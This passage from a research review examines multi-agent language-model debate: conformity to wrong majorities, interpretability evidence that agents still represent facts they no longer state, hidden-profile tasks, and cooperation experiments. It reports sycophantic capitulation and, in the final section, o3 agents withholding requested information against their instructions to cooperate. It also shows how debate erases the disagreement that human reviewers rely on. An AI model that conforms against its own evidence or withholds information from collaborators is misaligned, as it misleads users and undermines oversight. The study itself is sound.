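When an agent had at least one ally, switches from a wrong answer to the right one were more common than the reverse. Among agents with three allies, a single dissenter with the right answer changed the answers of 18.9% of those who were wrong, while a single dissenter with a wrong answer changed the answers of 6.3% of those who were right. The dissenters gave only their answers, without arguments, so the agents probably found the right option more plausible when they looked at it again.

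The pattern reverses for an agent when no peer shares its answer, and the reversal is stronger when the agent reads its peers' reasoning. Correct agents in this position gave up their answer 68.4% of the time when they saw only their peers' answers and 95.9% of the time when they also read the reasoning. Qu and colleagues concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct, but they tested agents against unanimous peers, so the two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

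The researchers also controlled how many peers were right. For each of 250 questions, they chose one agent that had answered wrongly and kept its answer when reconsidering alone, then showed it four invented peer answers. When three peers agreed on one wrong option and the fourth gave a different wrong option, 5.6% of the agents ended up right. When the fourth peer gave the right answer instead, 14.0% did. The figure rose to 61.2% with two right peers and 89.2% with three.

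Going from no correct peers to one introduces the right answer but leaves the wrong majority at three. The later steps also shrink that majority. The largest rise came when right and wrong answers became equal in number, so an agent's chance of correction depends heavily on how many of its peers were right before the debate began.

### What an argument adds

Hao and colleagues ran a side experiment on arguments with 500 cases, each with one peer and a fixed wrong answer. The peer's message took four forms. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer, in percent.

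| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic filler | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and a wrong argument about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The researchers drew the cases from questions on which GPT-4o had already given up a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning, so these rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce, and the differences between rows are more informative. Filler that only looked like reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek less likely. An argument about the question persuaded all three models more often than filler did, by 9 to 25 points. This is good evidence that content persuades, although those arguments were also about 100 tokens longer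 than the filler.

An agent's own new reasoning may also affect its answer, because the agent writes that reasoning after reading its peers' messages and before answering. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) separates the effect of the messages from that of the reasoning by forcing an answer as soon as the agent has read the messages.

### A panel that agrees after one round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge whether each of 600 short programs was correct. Shu determined the true answers by running each program against a full set of tests, whose results the models never saw. The models first voted independently. Then, in each of three debate rounds, they read their six peers' anonymized verdicts and up to 400 characters of each peer's reasoning.

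| Round | Unanimous panels (%) | Verdicts changed (%) | Majority correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5 | | 91.8 |
| Debate round 1 | 95.2 | 11.8 | 92.4 |
| Debate round 2 | 98.6 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| Debate round 3 | 99.3 | 0.1 | 92.4 |

Almost all of the change came in the first exchange. Accuracy rose by two programs. In a smaller test on mathematics problems, unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% after one round.

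These figures describe 291 of the 600 programs. Whenever the software could not find a verdict in a judge's reply, it dropped that program from all later rounds, and it dropped 277 in the first debate round. The dropped programs were harder. The blind panel had split four to three on 31.1% of them, compared with 3.7% of the kept programs, and its vote had been right on 70.8% of them, compared with 92.0% of the kept programs. Comparing the blind votes on all 600 programs with the debated votes on the kept ones would therefore overstate the fall in disagreement by about 13 points. Shu avoids this by following the same 291 programs throughout.

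One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. A panel of six without it still went from 55.4% to 95.3% unanimity in one round. But that panel's results cover only 298 programs, so excluding the model does not recover the contested cases. The rapid move to unanimity is well established for fairly easy programs, but nobody knows how the panel would have behaved on most of the hard ones.

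### What disagreement is worth

Debate can make a panel's vote less useful even when its accuracy holds, because people and software use disagreement to decide which answers to check. In the blind round, the panel was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, all unanimously. Sending every split vote to a human reviewer would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards.

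That signal was weaker than it sounds, because about 176 of the 291 blind votes were split, so the reviewer would have had to read 60% of the programs to catch 67% of the errors. Narrow splits were more informative. Across all 600 blind votes, the panel was right on 65.3% of the programs where it split four to three and on 85.5% of the others.

Shu also measures the loss with a second kind of check, in which the result of running a program on a fifth of its tests replaces one judge's vote. Let $s$ be the number of the seven judges who call a program correct, and let the margin be

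$$m = |2s - 7|$$

A unanimous panel has $m = 7$ and a four-to-three split has $m = 1$. Replacing one vote changes $s$ by at most one, so it can change the majority only when $m = 1$. The expected change in accuracy is therefore

$$\Delta A = P(m=1)\,\bigl[\,P(\text{fix} \mid m=1) - P(\text{break} \mid m=1)\,\bigr]$$

where "fix" means that the new vote turns a wrong majority right and "break" means the reverse. However good the check is, it has no effect if debate has removed the narrow splits.

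Shu replaced each judge in turn on each program, for 2,037 replacements per round. In the blind round, eight replacements changed the panel's decision, all for the better, and in the debated rounds none did. The eight came from only two programs, so the measured benefit of the check is small, but the formula applies to any panel that votes this way. One way to keep the benefit is to run the check before the agents read each other's responses.

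### How much of the agreement is conformity

In Shu's panel, 96.3% of the changed verdicts moved toward the majority that the judge had seen. This is weaker evidence than it looks for the common view that debate mainly makes agents conform, because with only two possible verdicts, any dissenting judge that changes its verdict joins the majority, whatever the reason. Shu therefore reran the first debate round under other conditions, and 280 programs had usable verdicts in all of them. The unanimity figures for the last two rows are calculated from the shares that Shu reports.

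| Condition | Unanimous panels (%) | Share of the rise under full debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 43.2 | |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2 | 69 |
| A second look without peers | 83.6 | 79.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6 | 91.5 |
| Full debate | 93.9 | 100 |

Most of the agreement formed without any messages, possibly because most of the programs were correct and a judge that had wrongly found a fault withdrew the objection on a second look. The peers' real verdicts raised unanimity by about six points, and their reasoning raised it by a further 4.3. The second increase may be due to the longer prompt as well as the arguments.

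Conformity does occur. One judge that had correctly found a bug changed its verdict, writing "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation". Shu also reports that 89.5% of the changes under random verdicts went toward the random majority, and takes this to mean that the displayed verdicts influence the judges. This is weak evidence, because each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", so six of them produce a majority for "correct" about 92% of the time and a majority for "incorrect" about 1% of the time. A judge that switched to "correct" for reasons unrelated to the displayed verdicts would nearly always appear to be following the majority.

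The results for GPT-4o are consistent with Shu's. Of the 2,436 answers that changed when agents saw their peers' answers, 55% came from agents that had also changed their answers without peers, though not always to the same answer, and 39% met the definition of strict conformity.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, place more weight on conformity. Each of their teams had ten copies of one small open model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The agents first answered independently, then revised their answers over two rounds. In the debates, each agent read all nine peers' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In one control the agents revised alone, and in another they read their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. The tests were GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a set of difficult multiple-choice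 questions.

"Modal sycophancy", the rate at which agents adopt their peers' most common answer, reached 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard. This rate almost certainly includes agents that already held that answer. When the agents read about unrelated problems, the rate was 25.4%, about what chance would produce on questions with four options. On average, 87% of the agents agreed on one answer before they exchanged any messages.

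The share of agents giving the most common answer is easier to interpret. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, it rose from 58.4% in the first round to 73.0% when the agents revised alone and to 83.5% when they debated, so more than half of the rise occurred without peers. On MMLU-Hard, it fell to 81.7% when they revised alone and rose to 90.1% when they debated, so peers account for all of the added agreement. Conformity is thus part of debate's effect, but its share varies with the model and the task.

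Agents conformed little in the most damaging debates. On GSM-Hard, agents running on Ministral-3-8B abandoned right answers 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' messages, and the share giving the most common answer was lower after debate (42.3%) than after revision alone (55.2%). The messages seem to have confused the agents, which gave a variety of wrong answers.

Stated agreement is not a reliable sign of influence, because an agent can say it is convinced and still keep its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) therefore records stated agreement separately from changes in the agent's answer.

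### Majorities that are wrong

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) measured how often debate corrects a wrong majority, which could not happen if agents only ever moved toward the larger side. The agents solved puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. Teams, usually of three agents, debated the characters' roles one at a time, and after each debate every agent decided whether to revise its own answer.

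Agents that began a round in a majority with the right answer kept it more than 97% of the time. When agents began in a majority with a wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, did so in only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses independent correction, especially in weaker models.

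The comparison cannot establish that pressure is the cause. An agent in a wrong majority has made the mistake itself, and sometimes all three agents have made it, so nobody offers the right role. A weaker model is also less able to recognise a sound objection. Hao and colleagues' test with invented peers is clearer because it kept the wrong agents the same and changed only their peers' answers. When one peer was right and three were wrong, the agents gave the right answer 14.0% of the time, which is low, as in the puzzles.

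Wu and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the final result. Corrections of wrong majorities were rare but had the largest positive effect, which grew as the puzzles became harder. This is partly because of the voting rule, under which breaking up a wrong majority counts far more than joining a right one. It also helps explain why the vote did not change in the GPT-4o experiment while individual answers improved.

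### Debate compared with the same effort spent alone

Debate gives each agent its peers' messages and more attempts at the question, so a fair comparison must give the competing method a similar amount of computation. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revision alone but never had a higher percentage of right answers at the main setting.

| Test and model | One agent, one attempt | Ten agents in debate | Ten agents revising alone | Ten agents reading about unrelated problems |
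|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled with debate (first two columns), but the agents did at least as well without useful messages from each other (last two columns). For Llama, the differences between debate and revision alone could be due to chance. In a repeat of the GSM-Hard test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with revision alone.

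A limit on reply length can distort comparisons between debate and revision alone. With a limit of 350 tokens on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of Ministral's replies in the last debate round broke off before reaching an answer, and debate scored 26 points below revision alone. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3 points. As in Shu's panel, part of the apparent effect of peers on judgment came from replies that the software could not read.

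Voting over independent answers is an even simpler alternative to debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares the two methods for 23 small models. Three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions. But debate had no advantage over a vote among nine separate answers from the same model, which takes the same number of calls. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In Shu's panel, nearly all the loss of disagreement also happened in the first exchange.

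*PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with similar results, including one in which a single agent matched or beat debate when both had the same number of reasoning tokens. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, debate by itself leaves an agent's expected accuracy unchanged.

Wu and colleagues' puzzles are the main evidence that debate can improve accuracy. With four characters, the team solved 17.3% of puzzles before debate and 69.3% afterwards. With eight characters, the share rose from 3.3% to 36.0%. Part of the team's gain comes from a low starting point. The team voted on each character separately, which could combine roles from different agents into a solution that none of them had proposed, so before debate the vote was right less often than the average agent. But the agents' own accuracy also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% on the four-character puzzles, far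 more than in any of the controlled studies of debate.

Several differences could account for this. The puzzles were hard for the agents at the outset, whereas GPT-4o's first vote was already right on three quarters of the MMLU-Pro questions. Wu and colleagues' default team also mixed three different models, whose errors probably overlap less than those of identical copies, and they found modest gains from diversity when the models were strong. Finally, their procedure had each agent reconsider the puzzle once for every character, with an instruction to check one role at a time. This repeated checking might improve answers even without peers. They did not test agents working through the characters alone, which would show how much of the gain came from the debate.

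## What a model's internal state shows when it gives in

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may have dropped its own view or only stopped stating it. Social psychologists call the first private acceptance and the second public compliance. Researchers can't tell the two apart in a language model from a transcript, but if they run the model themselves, they can inspect the numbers it computes before it writes its answer.

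### Reading a word before the model writes it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, a long list of numbers the model keeps for each position in the text. After the last layer, a fixed conversion turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring token is the most likely to come next. An older tool, the logit lens, applies this conversion to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. It can miss information that later layers still have to transform.

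The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, allows for those later layers. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how small changes in an intermediate hidden state alter the final one, average this over a body of ordinary text, and use the average to translate the intermediate state before converting it to word scores. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $h_L$ the final one and $W_U$ the matrix that produces the scores, the two lenses compute

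$$\text{logit lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) \qquad \text{J-lens: } W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \quad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

The J-lens ranks the words that the model is ready to say at that point, including words that it never writes.

### A middle fact that nobody states

In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) used the J-lens on agents that gave in to a majority. They first tried to read the letter of the agent's own answer to multiple-choice questions. To check the method, they had a coordinator order the agent to report a particular letter whatever its own answer was. The J-lens ranked the agent's own letter first in none of 1,000 cases, so the method could not detect a disagreement known to exist.

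They therefore looked for a fact on the way to the answer:

1. An agent completes a statement alone, such as one that asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The answer, Madrid, depends on a middle fact, Spain, which appears nowhere in the text. Ni and Zou call it the bridge.
2. Scripted peers, usually three, all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. It is the right answer to a different question, whose bridge is Italy.
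3. A moderator asks the agent to complete the statement again, with its first answer still in the prompt.
4. At the point where the second answer begins, the J-lens ranks the whole vocabulary, which has between 128,000 and 262,000 tokens. The researchers check whether "Spain" is among the top 100.

The score is how often the original bridge reaches the top 100 minus how often an unrelated control bridge does, averaged over a set of layers. A score of 0 means no trace, and 1 is the maximum. For each model, Ni and Zou fixed the layers and hypotheses before collecting the test data. They used only facts whose two steps the model could complete both separately and together, 3 to 9% of the collection depending on the model.

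The table covers the main experiment and a follow-up that hid the agent's earlier answer. The scores are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible (%) | J-lens score | Logit-lens score | Gave in, earlier answer hidden (%) | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 73 | 0.29 |
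| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 71 | 0.25 |

With the earlier answer visible, agents in three of the four models still represented the original bridge while they stated the majority's answer. Ni and Zou call them silent dissenters. This trace of the original bridge is usually faint. When Ni and Zou counted only the top ten tokens, the score fell to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The high score for Qwen3.5-4B rests on only 54 agents, because so few gave in. On the same questions, the trace was weaker when agents gave in than when their peers had agreed with them, at 89% of its strength in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama.

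The evidence that the J-lens outperforms the logit lens is weaker than it appears in the table. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, the researchers had selected layers where the J-lens did better on a separate set of questions. When they compared ranks without a cut-off at 100, both lenses ranked the original bridge above the control, and the J-lens kept its advantage only for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama.

How often agents gave in also depended on which step their peers got wrong. When peers said that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy and that Italy's capital is Rome, 8% of Qwen3.5-4B's agents gave in, 49% of Qwen3.6-27B's, 52% of Gemma's and 97% of Llama's. When peers named the right country but the wrong capital, the figures were 0%, 6%, 24% and 8%. For three of the models, peers had much less influence when they named the right country, though these comparisons were exploratory.

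### Hiding the agent's earlier answer

An agent that can see its earlier answer might infer the bridge from it, since "Madrid" suggests "Spain". To test this, Ni and Zou replaced the earlier answer with "(answer submitted)" in one version and removed that turn in another, so that the agent first answered after hearing its peers. In all four models, agents that gave in still had a trace of the original bridge, with scores of 0.25 to 0.43 when the earlier answer was hidden and 0.21 to 0.50 when there was none. The model can therefore work out the bridge from the question alone while stating the majority's answer.

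Hiding its earlier answer also raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8% to 89%. Deutsch and Gerard's human subjects likewise yielded far less often after writing down their own judgment. Commitment may not explain the model's behaviour, though, because a visible earlier answer is also more text in favour of that answer. Unlike Qwen, Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden. Hao and colleagues repeated each agent's earlier answer in every prompt, and the same model could conform at quite different rates in a debate that omits those answers.

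Llama's score rose from 0.03 to 0.25 when its earlier answer was hidden, so the low first score did not mean the model had lost the fact. In a separate test where three copies of Llama debated freely, the 29 agents that gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one scored 0.20, even though they could see their earlier answers. Llama's near-zero score seems specific to the scripted set-up, in which it, unlike the other models, received its peers' statements as part of a user's message.

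In a control experiment, a coordinator ordered agents to state a given answer whatever they believed. The score for the original bridge was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other models. An agent that has been told what to write has no need to work out the question, so a low score is not evidence that the model's belief changed. A high score is still evidence that the model computed the bridge.

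### Whether the trace affects the answer

Ni and Zou also tried to bring agents back to their original answers by pushing the hidden state toward a chosen word. As a check, they pushed it toward the original answer, which became the most likely next word in 66 to 98% of cases. Pushing toward the original bridge restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated bridge. Pushing toward the original bridge had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

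In the Qwen models, then, the step from Spain to Madrid still works if something strengthens "Spain". The evidence is weaker for the larger model because its margins of error for the original and unrelated bridges meet. The researchers also chose the best strength for the push after seeing the results. Gemma's bridge was about as readable as Qwen3.6-27B's, so a readable bridge does not guarantee an effect on the answer. But the push acted at only one position and one layer at a time, so it may have missed the way Gemma uses the bridge.

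### Studies that find the right answer overwritten

Other researchers have looked for the right answer in the model's internal state and found that pressure weakens it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) put a user's wrong opinion before a multiple-choice question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no strong preference for any answer in the early layers. A preference for the right answer developed later, but it never became strong if the prompt included the user's opinion, and the model began to favor the user's answer at about layer 19 of 32. Replacing a late hidden state with one from a run without the opinion reduced agreement with the user, and the reverse swap produced agreement. In Llama, the researchers swapped states at layer 32, the last layer, so we can infer little from this result about where the change begins.

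Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, added a hint from a medical student or a doctor to medical exam questions. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to identify the correct answer letter from hidden states recorded without a hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where a doctor's wrong hint changed the model's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% in the late layers, below the 25% expected from guessing. The probes now identified the hinted letter instead, and Joswin and colleagues conclude that the model had erased the correct one.

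In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B prewritten arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer, and it gave up 75.75% of the answers it had been confident about. They then copied hidden states from a run without these arguments into the run with them. Copying at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, while copying at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the right answer, so the loss happens between those layers.

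Kumarappan and Mujoo then broke the hidden state into separate features and restored the normal values of the hundred that had changed most under pressure. The probability of the peers' answer fell by 21.9 points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5. They infer that pressure mainly suppresses the features the model normally reasons with. They also tested versions of the models that had not been trained on instructions and human feedback. These gave in at least as often as the trained versions in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is evidence against Du and colleagues' suggestion that such training makes agents agreeable.

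### Whether the findings conflict

These findings mostly do not conflict with Ni and Zou's, because these studies read the answer from the model's internal state, while Ni and Zou read a fact that leads to the answer. A model that is about to write "B" must favour "B" by its last layer, so the disappearance of "C" from that position shows little more than that the model gave in. It does not show that the model can no longer work out the right answer. Ni and Zou's failed experiment with answer letters supports this, since the agent's own letter was missing even when a coordinator had dictated the reply.

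An example from Joswin and colleagues shows how both findings can hold. Gemma-2-9B had to choose the expected urine values for a diabetic patient who had gone without insulin. Its written reasoning was correct with and without the physician's hint, and included low bicarbonate. With the hint, however, the model chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. It still had the knowledge it needed to answer correctly, and the hint changed only its choice of option.

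The findings come closest to conflicting on Llama. Kumarappan and Mujoo place the damage at layers 14 to 18. Ni and Zou tried to read Llama's bridge from layers 17 to 23 and found almost nothing while the earlier answer was visible, which fits with suppression that also reaches the facts behind the answer. But they could read the bridge at the same layers when they hid the earlier answer, so the suppression depends on the prompt.

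*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found that a model can agree with a false claim while still carrying an internal signal that the claim is false. In twelve models, many of the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that responded most strongly to false statements on their own also responded most strongly to a user's wrong opinion. Switching these heads off in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with users' false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%. The signal evidently helps the model resist false claims. In 70-billion-parameter models, switching off the heads did not have the same effect, and their role was harder to isolate.

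### Why a represented fact is not yet a belief

Ni and Zou say that their method shows what an agent represents, not what it believes. A person who believes that the Sagrada Familia is in Spain will normally rely on this when answering related questions, and will not also believe that it is in Italy. The trace in Ni and Zou's agents need not work like this. It appeared even in agents that had never given an answer of their own, so it can arise simply because the question mentions a famous church. The agents that gave in also represented the bridge behind their peers' answer, with scores of 0.40 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.21 for Gemma and 0.16 for Qwen3.6-27B. If each trace were a belief, these agents would, on average, lean toward both countries.

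A model's internal judgment may also have little influence on its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to check a proposed answer and, separately, to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100% of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. The researchers could read the verdict from Llama's hidden states, but shifting those states along the direction that represents the verdict barely changed the final answer. The corresponding shift did change Gemma's answers.

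The probabilities that models assign to their answers show little sign of reluctance. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had abandoned a right answer gave the wrong answer they switched to an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 before the pressure. This is evidence against hesitation but not against compliance, because the probability describes what the model is about to write, and a person who complies may also speak firmly.

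If the traces were views that agents held back, counting them should improve a group's decision. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates by counting the candidate answer that the J-lens ranked highest for each agent as its hidden vote. After one exchange, hidden votes were no more accurate than stated votes for any model, and for Qwen3.5-4B they were less accurate (71% against 76%). Hidden votes were more accurate only in the later rounds of Qwen3.6-27B's debates, where they stayed above 65% accuracy while stated votes fell to between 30% and 44%. Conformity does not explain that fall, since only two of the 648 agents that had been right after the first exchange adopted a peer's answer, while 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given.

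## Experiments in which each agent holds part of the evidence

In the debates described so far, every agent sees the whole question, and a group can often do as well by voting as by talking. Voting stops working when each agent holds only part of the evidence, because the agents may all be unable to reach the right answer alone. They have to tell each other what they know, but they may never mention a fact that matters, mention it and then not use it, or accept a false claim.

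### The hidden-profile task

The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the standard test of this problem in 1985. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four village leaders must choose where to evacuate:

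| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| All four | A bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready with supplies |
| All four | A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers |
| All four | A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill, where the school lacks privacy; a mudslide blocks the trails |
| Agent 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
| Agent 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
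| Agent 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel |
| Agent 4 | A massive fire blocks the supply truck |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice. But agents 1 and 2 hold facts that together mean the bridge will flood, and agents 3 and 4 hold facts that together mean the tunnel is closed, so only the driveway to North Hill is left. None of these four facts rules out a town by itself, so all the agents start with a wrong answer. If they agree on East Town after a round of pleasantries, they never mention the facts that would have led them to North Hill.

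*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that majority voting and averaging preferences can't solve such a task. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which human groups talked much more about facts that everyone knew than about facts that only one member knew, and found the right option less often than groups whose members all had the full information. Shared facts may come up more often partly because more people can mention them.

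Exchanging conclusions may not help even if every agent reasons perfectly. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one the shop delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent will correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whatever it has seen. Let $Y$ be the answer, $S$ the shared information, $U$ all the private evidence and $P^*$ the agents' exact probabilities. The information lost by reporting only probabilities is

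$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$. In the example, the two reports leave a coin toss ($\log 2$) and the two facts leave no uncertainty, so the loss is $\log 2$, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. In a larger version of this task, combining the agents' probabilities by the best available formula gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. Passing the underlying facts to one model gave it in all 60.

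### Facts that nobody mentions

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 write the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when given only the shared facts and one private fact. They then tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

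After discussion, 30.1% of agents chose the right option on average, compared with 80.7% of single agents that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% for a single agent with all the facts. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. The selection of tasks guarantees that agents start with low accuracy, but it does not explain why discussion improved it so little.

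The researchers also gave the three handwritten tasks to groups of four people. People chose correctly 12.5% of the time before a 15-minute chat, 38.5% afterwards, and 60.4% when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly 0.8% of the time before discussion, 23.3% afterwards, and 73.3% with all the facts. Discussion therefore gave people about half of the improvement that having all the facts would give, and the agents about a third.

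In the transcripts, weaker models quickly settled on the option that the shared facts favoured, with messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town". Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents asked for missing facts and pointed out when a peer's fact was new to them. These are only selected examples, but an experiment on 18 of the tasks tests the same explanation. In one condition, each agent's first message automatically included all its facts. In another, an extra agent summarised what the others had disclosed in each round. The table gives the percentage of agents that chose correctly.

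| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Every agent's facts in its first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The size of these gains is uncertain because the baselines are oddly low compared with the same models' scores on larger sets of tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 32.1% on the 58 tasks for four agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% on the whole set, so either the 18 tasks were unusually hard or the procedure differed. It is clearer that both models could solve nearly all the tasks once the facts were in the conversation.

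The prompt may explain some of the silence. Agents were told to reply in one or two sentences and were not told that they had different information. On the three handwritten tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents about the difference raised accuracy from 23.3% to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. But short replies cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks when each agent was asked, over two rounds, for one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option, so its agents could pick out useful facts when prompted to.

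More rounds of discussion did not reliably raise accuracy. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty, though the margins of error are wide. Discussion added 34.8 points in groups of three and 0.6 points in groups of seven. However, the larger groups had only five tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five.

Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2%, which is evidence that early agreement had been lowering it. The same change cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. Gemini's groups were already finding the hidden facts on those tasks, and the dissenter probably disrupted their discussions.

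### Agents that do not send what others ask for

An agent in HiddenBench has to guess that its peers lack a fact, but in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), a public directory listed who held each piece of information. Ten copies of a model worked for 20 rounds on tasks that each required four specific pieces. An agent could ask for a piece, send one, or submit a finished task. Sending cost nothing, and the sender kept its copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the whole system's revenue, but each agent earned revenue only from the tasks it submitted itself.

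A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted immediately completed 204 tasks. To find out why the models did worse, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the software made every necessary request and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the software answered every request the agents made. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the program's 204.

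| Model | Ordinary play | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

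Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was poor at making them or submitting its work. OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the software answered requests in their place, but badly when they had to answer themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models withheld information.

The conclusion is well supported for o3. A text search found phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting their own tasks first in 39.3% of the private notes that o3 agents wrote before acting, and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 agents. Paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece of information raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, so its agents were able to share. Some of the withholding may have come from misreading the rules. One agent wrote "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although agents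 lose nothing by sending information.

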